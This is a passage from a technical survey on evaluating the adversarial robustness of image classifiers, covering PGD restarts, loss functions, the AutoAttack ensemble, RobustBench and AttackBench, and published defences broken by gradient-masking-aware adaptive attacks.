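An attacker needs 5 runs for a 95% chance of at least one success if p = 0.5, 29 if p = 0.1, 299 if p = 0.01 and 2,995 if p = 0.001. For small p the number is roughly 3/p. In the earlier two-neuron example p was 1/2, so a few restarts were enough.

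The formula also shows why a levelling curve is weak evidence that an attack has found every counterexample. If 2% of test images have counterexamples that each run finds with probability 0.0001, a hundred restarts lower the attack accuracy by only 0.02 points on average, so the curve looks flat while the estimate is still nearly two points too high.

If the loss is still rising when an attack run ends, the run needs more steps, because a restart with the same number of steps would probably also stop too early. A restart is needed when the run has settled at a local maximum where the model still classifies the input correctly, since further small steps would keep it there.

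Xie and colleagues measured the trade-off between steps and restarts by splitting 100 steps of their own attack into one, two or five runs. Attack accuracy on one CIFAR-10 network rose from 67.72% to 67.80% and then 68.18%, and the other five networks showed the same pattern. Runs of 20 steps were evidently too short. Restarts can matter more when runs are long. Gowal and colleagues used an attack that targets each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with 1,000 steps per run. Raising the number of runs per class from 20 to 180 lowered attack accuracy from 88.89% to 88.45% on one MNIST network and from 92.96% to 92.05% on another. On CIFAR-10, however, they found that further restarts of ordinary PGD had almost no effect. They advise tuning the loss and step size with a single run, then using the remaining computation for restarts.

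### The choice of loss

An attacker wants a negative margin, but PGD can maximize any function whose larger values tend to produce one. Three losses are common. In each, f_y is the logit, or score, of the true class.

- Cross-entropy, the usual training loss: −log p_y, where pᵢ = exp(fᵢ)/Σexp(fⱼ) is the probability that the network assigns to class i.
- Margin loss: max over i ≠ y of fᵢ, minus f_y. This is the margin with its sign reversed.
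- Difference of logits ratio (DLR): the margin loss divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.

The gradient of the cross-entropy can be written as

Σ over i ≠ y of pᵢ·∇(fᵢ − f_y)

so it pulls towards every wrong class at once, in proportion to that class's probability. This causes trouble when the network is very confident. Suppose the margin is 10, so that the leading rival's probability is about exp(−10), or 0.00005. Multiplying all scores by 100 changes no prediction, but the probability becomes about exp(−1000), which a computer using ordinary single precision stores as zero. If all the pᵢ round to zero, so does the gradient, and PGD stops moving. In the two-neuron example the scores themselves were flat, so only a new starting point could help. Here they still have a slope, so the remedy is to rescale them or change the loss. The margin loss does not have this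 problem at ordinary scales, since multiplying the scores by a constant leaves the signs of its gradient unchanged. DLR goes further and cancels the constant altogether.

Croce and Hein showed that the scale of a network's scores can weaken a PGD attack. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with a method that controls neural level sets, almost every component of the cross-entropy gradient was zero. Dividing the scores by a constant, which doesn't change any prediction, restored the gradient and made the same attack much stronger.

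The table below shows some of their results on CIFAR-10 at a radius of about 8/255. Every attack is PGD with momentum, a step size of ε/4, 100 steps and five restarts, so only the loss differs between columns.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 44.81% | 45.77% | 46.30% |
| Neural level sets | 78.94% | 40.21% | 50.03% |
| Adversarial interpolation training | 71.48% | 66.67% | 56.61% |

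Each loss is the strongest on one of the three networks. The choice makes little difference on the first network, but the wrong loss nearly doubles the apparent robustness of the second. The best loss can also depend on the step size. With the largest steps, DLR reduced the second network's accuracy to 44.45%, close to the result with the margin loss. Croce and Hein found that when each loss used its best step-size rule on each network, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. They prefer DLR because its failures are milder.

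Maximising cross-entropy can also make an attack miss a misclassified point even without rounding. For example, suppose two wrong classes each score 0.1 below the true class at one point, giving a cross-entropy of 1.03. At a second point, one wrong class scores 0.2 above the true class and the other scores 3 below it, giving a cross-entropy of 0.82. An attack that maximises cross-entropy selects the first point, although only the second is misclassified. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) constructs a three-class linear classifier for which the point that exactly maximises cross-entropy is classified correctly, while an attack on the margin finds a misclassified point within the same radius.

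No single loss works best in every case, so an attack can switch between several. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) changes the loss partway through a run. Switching between cross-entropy and the margin loss lowered accuracy under attack by an average of 1.05 points, and switching between cross-entropy and DLR lowered it by 1.39.

### One target class at a time

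The margin loss also has a weakness, because it targets only the wrong class that currently has the highest score. Gowal and colleagues illustrate this with a linear classifier that has one input and three classes. Within the radius, class 2 can overtake the true class if the input moves left, but class 1 can't if it moves right, even though its score rises. A run that starts in the right half follows class 1 to the edge and fails. One random start therefore succeeds with probability p = 0.5, and at least one of two succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5² = 75%. In a harder version, two starts succeed only 25% of the time, so p is about 0.13.

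Their MultiTargeted attack runs once for each wrong class t, maximising f_t − f_y. In the example, two runs always succeed. They prove more generally that C − 1 runs find the worst perturbation in the box for any linear classifier with C classes, because each difference f_t − f_y is linear and has no local maximum in which a run could get stuck. One FGSM step per wrong class would be enough for such a classifier. In a million random linear classifiers with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starts broke 96.16% of the inputs that had a counterexample, and 92.39% of those for which only one wrong class was reachable.

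MultiTargeted works well on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, which are close to linear within a small box. With 1,000 steps and 180 runs per image for both attacks, it reduced one such network's accuracy to 44.05%, against 44.51% for tuned PGD, and another's to 53.07%, against 53.70%. On a less linear MNIST network, with ten times as many runs, ordinary PGD was stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21% against 88.43% for MultiTargeted. MultiTargeted was stronger again on a smaller and more linear MNIST network (73.56%, against 74.13% for PGD), which supports Gowal and colleagues' explanation. The choice of attack can also change how networks rank, as two ImageNet networks that ordinary PGD separated were about equally robust under MultiTargeted.

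Croce and Hein found the same difference between datasets on a larger sample. With the DLR loss, targeted Auto-PGD was stronger than the untargeted version on 35 of 36 networks for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, by as much as 12.48 points. The targeted attack had nine runs and the untargeted one had five, so part of this gain may come from the extra computation. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was stronger on six of nine networks despite having fewer runs.

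### More varied starting points

Starting points drawn uniformly from the box differ far more in their pixels than in their scores, because the effects of random changes to thousands of pixels mostly cancel out. *Diversity Can Be Transferred* (Tashiro, Song and Ermon, 2020) reports that, on a robust CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the score vectors at uniform starting points was only 0.38. The paper's method, output diversified sampling, draws a random weight for each class and takes two gradient steps to increase the weighted sum of the scores. Ordinary PGD then begins from the resulting point. With these starting points, the average distance rose to 6.41.

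To isolate the effect of the starting point, Tashiro and colleagues gave PGD two fewer steps, offsetting the two extra steps used to choose that point. With 20 restarts, accuracy under attack fell from 46.06% to 44.45% on CIFAR-10 and from 43.5% to 42.3% on ImageNet, but only from 90.31% to 90.21% on MNIST. They suggest that the MNIST network is less non-linear, so varying the pixels already varies the scores. This seems to conflict with the finding of Gowal and colleagues that MNIST networks are the less linear ones near a test image. Random class weights may have much the same effect as separate target classes, which also help more on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

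The two papers attacked the same adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, so their results are directly comparable:

| Attack | Steps × runs | Gradient evaluations | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, uniform starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 46.06% |
| PGD, diversified starts | 20 × 20 | 400 | 44.45% |
| Tuned PGD, uniform starts | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.51% |
| MultiTargeted | 1,000 × 180 | 180,000 | 44.05% |
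| Tuned PGD, diversified starts | 150 × 20 | 3,000 | 44.00% |

Choosing better starting points helped more than using 450 times as much computation. The last two attacks work differently, and their results agree to within 0.05 points. This is encouraging, but both attacks rely on the same gradients and could be missing the same counterexamples.

### Recent single attacks

Xie and colleagues define the margin on probabilities instead of scores and maximise p_max − p_y, where p_max is the highest probability of any wrong class. Every class affects these probabilities, so the gradient depends on all classes but still focuses on the most probable wrong one. They compared losses on 29 of the most robust published networks, keeping the rest of PGD fixed. The new loss beat the best of cross-entropy, margin and DLR on all 29, by 0.03 to 1.56 points. The average gain on ImageNet, which has a thousand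 classes, was 1.22 points.

The full attack, PMA, uses only one of the two probabilities as its loss for the first 25 steps and the difference between them for the other 75. It improved on the best earlier single attack by at most 0.22 points. It usually came within a few tenths of a point of AutoAttack, the standard ensemble, while taking about 3% as long. However, these networks all had usable gradients. If p_y is almost 1, the gradient of the new loss vanishes, as the gradient of cross-entropy does, so the results don't give a reason to expect PMA to work on a network with saturated scores.

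Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, address saturation directly with T-MIFPE, a loss that applies cross-entropy to rescaled scores. Before each step, it divides the scores by the gap between the top two and multiplies them by a factor chosen to minimise the worst-case rounding error. In 100-step PGD attacks where only the loss differed, T-MIFPE lowered accuracy under attack by 0.64 to 3.19 points compared with cross-entropy on 14 CIFAR-10 networks. On a fifteenth, the level-set network, accuracy fell from 79.12% to 40.12%. An earlier version with the factor fixed at 1 came within 0.2 points of these results on all 15 networks, so most of the benefit comes from rescaling the scores, not from the choice of factor. Yu and colleagues attribute the benefit to smaller rounding errors. But rescaling also changes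 the weights pᵢ, and therefore the direction of each step, which could explain part of the gain on networks that were not saturated.

On five MNIST networks, the gains were below 0.3 points, and the margin and DLR losses were both weaker than plain cross-entropy. T-MIFPE reduced one network's accuracy under attack to 86.59%, but Croce and Hein had already reduced it to 83.07% with Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients.

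## Ensembles of attacks tested on many published models

An attack that works well on most CIFAR-10 networks can do worse than random search on an MNIST network, and nobody can tell in advance which attacks a new network will resist. Researchers therefore run several attacks and combine their results for each image.

### The worst case for each input

An input counts as robust only if every attack in the ensemble fails, so the ensemble's attack accuracy is still an upper bound on true adversarial accuracy. In the invented example below, three attacks run on ten inputs that the network classifies correctly without perturbation. A cross marks each successful attack.

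| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Attack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack A | × | × | × | × | | | | | | | 60% |
| Attack B | | | × | × | × | | | | | | 70% |
| Attack C | × | | | | | × | | | | | 80% |
| Ensemble | × | × | × | × | × | × | | | | | 40% |

Attack A alone leaves 60% of the inputs unbroken, and the ensemble leaves 40%. Attack C is the weakest of the three, but without it the ensemble would leave 50%, because only C breaks input 6. A fourth attack could lower the ensemble's attack accuracy by breaking some of inputs 7 to 10, but it could not raise it, because inputs 1 to 6 stay broken as long as the evaluator keeps the earlier counterexamples. Averaging the three accuracies would give 70%, a worse estimate than attack A gives on its own. In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) criticize an earlier benchmark, DEEPSEC,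 for reporting such averages.

### The four attacks in AutoAttack

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack as an ensemble that anyone can run without choosing settings. They had found that even papers that tried to follow published advice on evaluation overestimated robustness. The ensemble runs four attacks in this order:

1. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy makes one run of 100 steps towards any wrong class.
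2. Targeted Auto-PGD on the DLR loss makes one run of 100 steps towards each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores on the clean image.
3. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the nearest boundary with each of nine wrong classes, again in 100 steps per class.
4. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries to the network and uses no gradients.

Cross-entropy is the usual loss in published evaluations, and Croce and Hein found that it works best on networks with random components. DLR covers networks on which the cross-entropy gradient vanishes. Its targeted version for a class t is

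−(f_y − f_t) / (f₍₁₎ − (f₍₃₎ + f₍₄₎)/2)

where f₍ₖ₎ is the k-th highest score. The untargeted denominator, f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎, would fail here whenever the target ranked third, because the loss would stay at −1.

FAB minimises the size of the perturbation instead of maximising a loss inside the box. At each step it treats the gap f_y − f_t as a linear function of the input and moves towards the nearest point where the gap would be zero. Under the ℓ∞ norm, and ignoring the limits at 0 and 1, reaching that point means changing each pixel value by

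(f_y − f_t) / Σ|∂(f_y − f_t)/∂xᵢ|

Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales the numerator and the denominator by the same factor, so the step stays the same. FAB succeeds if the smallest perturbation it finds is no larger than ε.

Square Attack changes a randomly placed square of pixels and keeps the change if it brings the network closer to an error. Because it needs only the output scores, it can make progress where the gradient is zero or misleading.

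Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break. Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, counted the passes through the network for an image that survives all four:

| Attack | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 | 100 |
| Targeted Auto-PGD, DLR | 900 | 900 |
| FAB | 1,827 | 900 |
| Square Attack | 5,000 | 0 |
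| Total | 7,827 | 1,900 |

An image that the first attack breaks needs at most 200 passes, and one that survives every attack needs 9,727. Apart from chance, the order of the attacks affects only the running time, since an image counts as broken if any attack succeeds. On the RobustBench project page, Croce and colleagues demonstrate a faster version, with only two Auto-PGD attacks, on 50 CIFAR-10 images. The network classified 46 of them correctly. The cross-entropy attack broke 19 of the 46, and the DLR attack then broke one of the remaining 27, so accuracy under attack was 52%, compared with 58% under an ordinary PGD attack.

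The user supplies the network, the images, the norm and the radius. Auto-PGD sets its step sizes automatically, and Croce and Hein kept all other settings the same across datasets and models. They chose the attacks in the ensemble by hand. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) replaces this choice with an automatic search over combinations of attacks.

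### What AutoAttack found in published models

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from recent papers. For 48 of them, accuracy under attack was lower than the published figure, by more than 10 points for 13 networks and by more than 30 points for 8. Some papers had tested only a subset of the images, so sampling may explain some of the small differences, but not the large ones. The developers of the remaining network had run 200-step PGD with 180 restarts and reported 52.81% accuracy, compared with 52.84% under AutoAttack.

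The table shows five of these networks. The first four are for CIFAR-10 at about 8/255 and the last is for MNIST at 0.3.

| Defence | Published | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Targeted Auto-PGD | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 47.04% | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Neural level sets | 43.17% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
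| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6% | 59.09% | 33.61% | 31.19% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| k-winners-take-all | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |
| Training on generated attacks (MNIST) | 94.61% | 94.05% | 93.56% | 94.74% | 88.00% | 87.99% |

Bilateral adversarial training was 11.6 points more robust than standard adversarial training by the published figures, but 14.7 points less robust under AutoAttack. Combining attacks image by image also mattered for this network, since its robust accuracy was 1.84 points lower under the full ensemble than under FAB, the strongest single attack on it.

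Targeted Auto-PGD alone gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 45 of the 49 networks, compared with 39 for FAB, 21 for Auto-PGD on cross-entropy and 17 for Square Attack. On the 25 CIFAR-10 networks that Croce and Hein list at exactly 8/255, the median difference in robust accuracy between targeted Auto-PGD and the whole ensemble was only 0.03 points, and the largest was 4.26. On MNIST, however, Square Attack was the strongest of the four attacks on eight of nine networks and tied for strongest on the ninth.

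The other three attacks are worth running because single attacks occasionally fail. Auto-PGD on cross-entropy left one CIFAR-10 network with 89.48% accuracy, while targeted Auto-PGD reduced its accuracy to zero. FAB failed completely on the k-winners-take-all network, leaving it at its clean accuracy of 79.28%. Targeted Auto-PGD was never more than 12 points behind the best attack in the ensemble, but that is still a large error for anyone who relies on it alone.

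Croce and Hein also tested randomised networks, for which they averaged 20 gradients at each step. All nine results were lower than the published figures, seven of them by more than 10 points. They recommended AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences, not as the strongest attack possible.

### RobustBench and its entry rules

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that tests submitted networks with AutoAttack. *VanillaBench* (2026), a study of how much clean accuracy robust networks lose, describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark in the field. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls AutoAttack the default test for defences.

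Croce and colleagues restrict entry to classifiers that a standard attack can assess fairly. A network must meet three conditions:

- Its gradients with respect to the input must generally be non-zero, because otherwise gradient attacks fail and the evaluation depends on weaker methods.
- It must give the same output every time for the same input. Randomness makes gradient estimates noisy, and even the meaning of robust accuracy changes when the prediction varies between runs.
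- It must not run an optimisation loop to classify an image, because computing gradients through the loop is difficult or very expensive.

Developers must also publish a paper and share the network's weights, though they need not make the weights public. RobustBench's maintainers then run AutoAttack themselves. They may temporarily list a network without its weights, but they mark the result as unverified. These rules exclude some defences that might work, but Croce and colleagues accept this bias to get more reliable figures.

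Anyone can submit a stronger attack on a listed network. The leaderboard therefore shows both the AutoAttack result and the best known result, meaning the lowest attack accuracy that anyone has reported to it, and ranks networks by the latter. As of late 2026, the leading results are:

| Dataset and radius | Network | Clean | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
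| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | The same network with MeanSparse | 93.60% | 73.10% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L trained with MIMIR | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L from an earlier robustness study | 78.92% | 59.56% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | 78.80% | 58.92% |

The CIFAR-10 leader dates from 2024, and its developers added 300 million synthetic images to the training data. Its best known accuracy is nearly 30 points above the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for the original adversarially trained network. The 0.12-point lead on ImageNet is much less meaningful, because RobustBench tests those networks on 5,000 images and the lead amounts to six of them.

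The list also omits some published results. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang et al. reported an ImageNet network 11.4 points more robust under AutoAttack than the previous record, but the network does not appear in RobustBench's table of downloadable ImageNet models.

### Comparing attacks on the same budget

RobustBench compares networks under one attack, but to compare attacks, researchers need a varied set of networks and a common limit on computation. Croce and colleagues warn that researchers often test new attacks on only one or two well-known networks, where there is little room left for improvement. On the original adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the best and second-best attacks differed by 0.03 points at the time.

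In *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks on five CIFAR-10 networks and four ImageNet networks. Each attack could use at most 2,000 forward and backward passes combined per image. They recorded the smallest perturbation with which each attack caused an error, rather than fixing one radius. The smallest perturbation found by any attack for each image served as the best known answer.

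An attack's score on one network is

(ρε₀ − A) / (ρε₀ − A\*)

where ρ is the clean accuracy and ε₀ is the radius at which the combined attacks break every image. A is the area under the attack's curve of accuracy against radius, from 0 to ε₀, and A\* is the same area for the combined attacks. Each area equals the average size of the smallest perturbations found, with a cap at ε₀ and a value of zero for images that the network already misclassifies.

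Suppose the best known perturbations for four correctly classified images are 2, 4, 6 and 8, in units of 1/255. Then A\* is 5 and ε₀ is 8. An attack that finds 2, 4, 7 and 8 has an area of 5.25 and scores (8 − 5.25)/(8 − 5), or about 92%. An attack would need to match the best known perturbation on every image to score 100%.

These are some of the best results under the ℓ∞ norm, averaged over networks:

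| Attack | CIFAR-10 score | CIFAR-10 time | ImageNet score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted Auto-PGD | 97.6% | 626 s | 99.2% |
| Auto-PGD | 97.5% | 712 s | 97% |
| Basic iterative method | 94.6% | 692 s | 98% |
| PDPGD | 90.8% | 285 s | 98.2% |

The basic iterative method is essentially PGD without a random start. PDPGD adjusts the perturbation and the weight on its size together, so it needs no separate search over radii. It took less than half as long as targeted Auto-PGD on CIFAR-10 but scored 6.8 points lower. On ImageNet it scored only one point below the best attack. No attack scored 100% under any norm, so Cinà and colleagues conclude that combining attacks can still improve an evaluation.

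An attack's score also depends on its software implementation. Auto-PGD from one popular library scored 77.5% on CIFAR-10, 20 points below the original code. That library makes five random starts by default instead of one, which uses up the budget before the attack has tried smaller radii. On ImageNet, the original code scored 39.1% and another library's version scored 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original defaults to cross-entropy loss and the other version to DLR loss. An evaluator who reports only that "Auto-PGD" failed has therefore left out the implementation and settings, which can greatly change the result.

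AttackBench covers only attacks that use gradients, so it does not show whether Square Attack would have found smaller perturbations on some networks.

Melamed and colleagues looked for a cheaper way to match the full AutoAttack ensemble. On ImageNet, AutoAttack's targeted attacks try only nine of 999 wrong classes, and the classes with the highest scores are not always the easiest to reach. Their method, MALT, takes the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes and estimates the distance to each as

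(f_y − f_t) / ‖∇f_y − ∇f_t‖

MALT ranks classes by dividing the score gap between each class and the true class by how quickly that gap can close. Suppose one class is 2 points behind the true class and its gap shrinks by 1 point per unit of distance, while another is 5 points behind and its gap shrinks by 5 points per unit. The second class is nearer, at a distance of 1 instead of 2. Melamed and colleagues prove that this rule finds the nearest class for a linear classifier under Euclidean distance. MALT then runs targeted Auto-PGD on the nine classes ranked nearest. On two ImageNet images where AutoAttack failed, MALT succeeded by targeting classes ranked 18th and 52nd by score.

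MALT's main advantage over AutoAttack is speed. It needs at most 1,900 passes per image, about a fifth of AutoAttack's 9,727, and in timed tests it was about 3.5 times as fast on CIFAR-100 and five times as fast on ImageNet. On the nine networks tested, it broke every image that AutoAttack broke and lowered accuracy under attack by a further 0 to 0.07 percentage points. On ImageNet, that gain was one to three images out of 5,000. On CIFAR-10, MALT's choice of target classes makes no difference, because there are only nine wrong classes and it targets all of them.

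These nine networks were all adversarially trained and had usable gradients. The results do not support dropping FAB and Square Attack when testing an unfamiliar defence, because those two attacks matter most on networks like k-winners-take-all or the MNIST networks.

### Networks on which AutoAttack overestimates robustness

For 83 of the 99 networks on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, the lowest known accuracy under attack equals the AutoAttack result. For another 11, it is at most 0.13 points lower. This suggests that AutoAttack's estimates are reliable, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because the two figures are also equal whenever nobody has submitted another attack.

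Four networks on the list have a best known accuracy more than two points below their AutoAttack result. Three of them are modified versions of other listed networks, as is a similar case on the RobustBench list for CIFAR-100:

| Modification | Dataset | AutoAttack | Best known | Best known for the unmodified network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 75.28% | 73.10% | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse | CIFAR-10 | 72.08% | 68.94% | 71.07% |
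| MeanSparse | CIFAR-100 | 44.78% | 42.25% | 42.66% |
| Neural ODE block | CIFAR-10 | 71.28% | 64.20% | 66.56% |

MeanSparse removes small variations in a trained network's internal features, which also disrupts the gradient. The stronger attack on it used Auto-PGD with a smooth substitute for the disrupted part of the gradient. For the neural ODE network, the evaluators ran Auto-PGD on the unmodified network and tried the resulting images on the modified one. In every row, the modification appears to be an improvement under AutoAttack alone, but not under the stronger attack.

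The fourth CIFAR-10 case is the k-winners-take-all network, which keeps only the largest activations in each layer. AutoAttack reduced its robust accuracy from the published 52.4% to 18.50%. Croce and colleagues then gave Square Attack 30 restarts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. They noticed that 18.50% was still too high because Square Attack had beaten the gradient attacks by more than 10 points, even though it doesn't use gradients.

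AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy more than 0.2 points below the level the gradient attacks reach. RobustBench marks the k-winners-take-all and neural ODE results as potentially unreliable, but not the MeanSparse results. The warning depends on Square Attack succeeding where the gradient attacks fail, so it cannot detect a network on which both fail.

### Errors that all the attacks share

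A score of 97.6% in AttackBench measures how close an attack comes to the smallest perturbations found by the tested attacks. Much smaller ones could exist, and if every attack missed them, the scores would not be any lower.

Suppose 20% of a network's test images are vulnerable and each of four attacks misses a tenth of them. The measured accuracy under each attack is then 82%, although the true figure is 80%. If the attacks miss images independently, all four miss only one in 10,000 vulnerable images on average, and the accuracy under the ensemble is 80.002%. If they all miss the same images, it is 82%, the same as under a single attack. The four attacks would also agree perfectly, which an evaluator could easily mistake for confirmation that 82% is correct.

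AutoAttack's variety makes such shared failures less likely, but three of its four attacks follow gradients, and the fourth, Square Attack, has a limited number of queries. Only a verifier's lower bound can limit the size of a shared error, and RobustBench does not compute one. One certifiably trained network on its CIFAR-10 list has a published bound. Its accuracy under AutoAttack is 32.64%, and its developers certified 32.24%, so the attacks missed counterexamples for at most 0.4% of the test images. The list gives no such bound for the leading network, which has a robust accuracy of 73.71%.

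## Defences that looked robust until the attack was changed

Several attacks can miss the same counterexamples, and the clearest cases are published defences that later researchers broke. Most of these defences suffered from gradient masking, meaning that the network had counterexamples but its gradient did not lead attacks to them. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine ICLR 2018 papers that reported robustness, without proof, against an attacker who knows the whole network. Seven relied on masked gradients, and new attacks defeated six of those completely and one partly.

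### Three ways to mask a gradient

A shattered gradient is missing or wrong, either because part of the defence has no useful derivative or because of rounding errors. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces each pixel value with l entries, where entry k is 1 if the value exceeds k/l and 0 otherwise. With ten entries, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually alters no entry, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and colleagues ran images through the real encoding but computed the gradient as if each entry were a ramp, min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1), a method they call backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradient is slightly wrong at every step but still leads to counterexamples.

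Thermometer encoding combined with adversarial training had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 under perturbations of about 8/255. Athalye and colleagues reduced this to 30% using BPDA, while adversarial training without the encoding had 47% accuracy under their attacks. They explain that the combined network was trained against a weak attack and so never learned to resist a stronger one.

Some defences make random choices while classifying an image, which makes their gradients stochastic. A gradient computed for one random draw may not help with the next, so the attacker averages gradients over many draws, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). One defence randomly switched off neurons, and its developers had tested it only with a one-step attack. Averaging ten gradients at each step of a longer attack reduced its accuracy to 0%. Another defence randomly resized and padded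 each image. Its developers had dismissed an attack over more random choices as computationally impossible, but EOT lowered the defence's accuracy from 32.8% to 0%.

Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence runs a long loop before it classifies the image. Each pass multiplies the gradient by some factor. After a hundred passes, a factor of 0.9 leaves about 0.003% of the gradient, and a factor of 1.1 makes it nearly 14,000 times as large. An attacker can avoid the loop by searching only among images that the loop would leave unchanged. Defense-GAN, a defence for MNIST, replaces each image with a similar one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found counterexamples among the generative network's own outputs, which a perfect version of the loop would not alter. The real loop altered them slightly, so the researchers had to use BPDA, which only partly broke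 the defence, leaving 55% accuracy.

### Thirteen defences and an attack for each

An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence, using knowledge of how it works. Few papers on defences tested one in 2017, about a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. Yet *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke all thirteen recent defences it examined. Many of the original evaluations had taken an attack that broke an earlier defence and reused it without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks used only known techniques and were simpler than the attacks they replaced, but no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences.

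One of the thirteen defences uses error-correcting codes. It gives each class a row of bits called a codeword and trains a separate network to predict each bit. The classifier chooses the class whose codeword is closest to the networks' outputs. Each network learns a different way of dividing the classes into two groups, which should make it hard to fool enough networks at once to change the prediction. The developers reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.031.

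They also reported nearly 40% accuracy at a radius of 0.5, but true adversarial accuracy at that radius is at most 10%. Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give every image the same class, and only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images belong to any one class. The developers had read these results as evidence against gradient masking, because accuracy fell as the radius grew.

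Tramèr and colleagues found the probable cause in the code. Each network ended in a sigmoid, a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The program then took a logarithm, applied a softmax to get class probabilities, and took another logarithm to compute the cross-entropy. This sequence is numerically unstable. For example, the sigmoid of 20 is about 1 − 2 × 10⁻⁹, which single precision rounds to 1. The usual formula for the sigmoid's slope, s(1 − s), where s is its output, then gives exactly zero.

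The revised attack removed the sigmoid and the first logarithm, and replaced cross-entropy with a margin loss. It targeted each of the nine wrong classes from five random starts, and kept any counterexample it found, even if it later moved off it.

| Attack at radius 0.031 | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original evaluation | 57% |
| Unstable steps removed, margin loss | under 20% |
| The same, with nine targets and five starts each | under 5% |

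Most of the drop in accuracy came from restoring the gradient. The extra targets and restarts are general-purpose improvements to the attack that usually lower accuracy by only a few points.

Another defence classified images by the distance from their internal features to a fixed centre for each class. Its top score was typically near 0 and the rest near −200, so attacks using cross-entropy loss worked badly. Dividing the scores by a constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%, but an attack that moved the features towards the centre of each wrong class reduced it to under 0.5%.

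To attack the k-winners-take-all defence, Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random perturbations at each of 100 steps. This smoothed out the jumps in the loss and reduced an adversarially trained network's accuracy under attack from a reported 50.0% to 0.16%.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make an evaluator suspect the attack. Each contradicts something that would hold if the attack were working well:

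- A one-step attack succeeds more often than a many-step attack. The longer attack has probably become stuck.
- An attack without access to the gradient beats one with full access. An attacker who knows the network could always ignore the gradient, so full access can't be a disadvantage. Counterexamples made on another network had reduced thermometer encoding to 67%, when the developers' own gradient attack left 80%.
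- Some images survive an attack with no limit on the perturbation. Such an attacker could simply replace the image with one from another class.
- Random sampling finds counterexamples where gradient attacks find none. After a few thousand random trials, Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of one MNIST defence to below 50%. It turned out to misclassify even unmodified images 5–10% of the time, because its predictions were so noisy.
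- A much larger radius does not increase the attack's success. The larger box contains the smaller one, so every earlier counterexample is still available.

If running an attack for more steps lowers accuracy, the original attack was too short. If accuracy does not change, the attack may have converged, as PGD does on many adversarially trained networks, or its gradient may be useless. Comparing the result with a gradient-free attack can help distinguish these two cases.

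Athalye and colleagues warned that these signs might not identify every case of masking, but researchers began to treat their absence as proof that gradients were not masked. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) objects to this practice, particularly for defences that add random noise. A defence can pass all five checks and still appear robust only because its gradients are masked.

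### Checking the attack

Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, turned such advice into six measurements that a program can make while an attack runs:

| Failure | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Missing gradient | The gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Noisy gradient | The loss differs by at least 10% on average at 100 random points very near the image | Average the loss over random draws |
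| Discarded success | The attack passes through a counterexample but returns a later point that is not one | Return the best point found |
| Stopped too early | The last ten steps account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or another step size |
| Wrong target | The result fools a simplified copy of the defence but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the loss |
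| Stuck in a flat region | The attack fails even with no limit on the perturbation | Change the loss |

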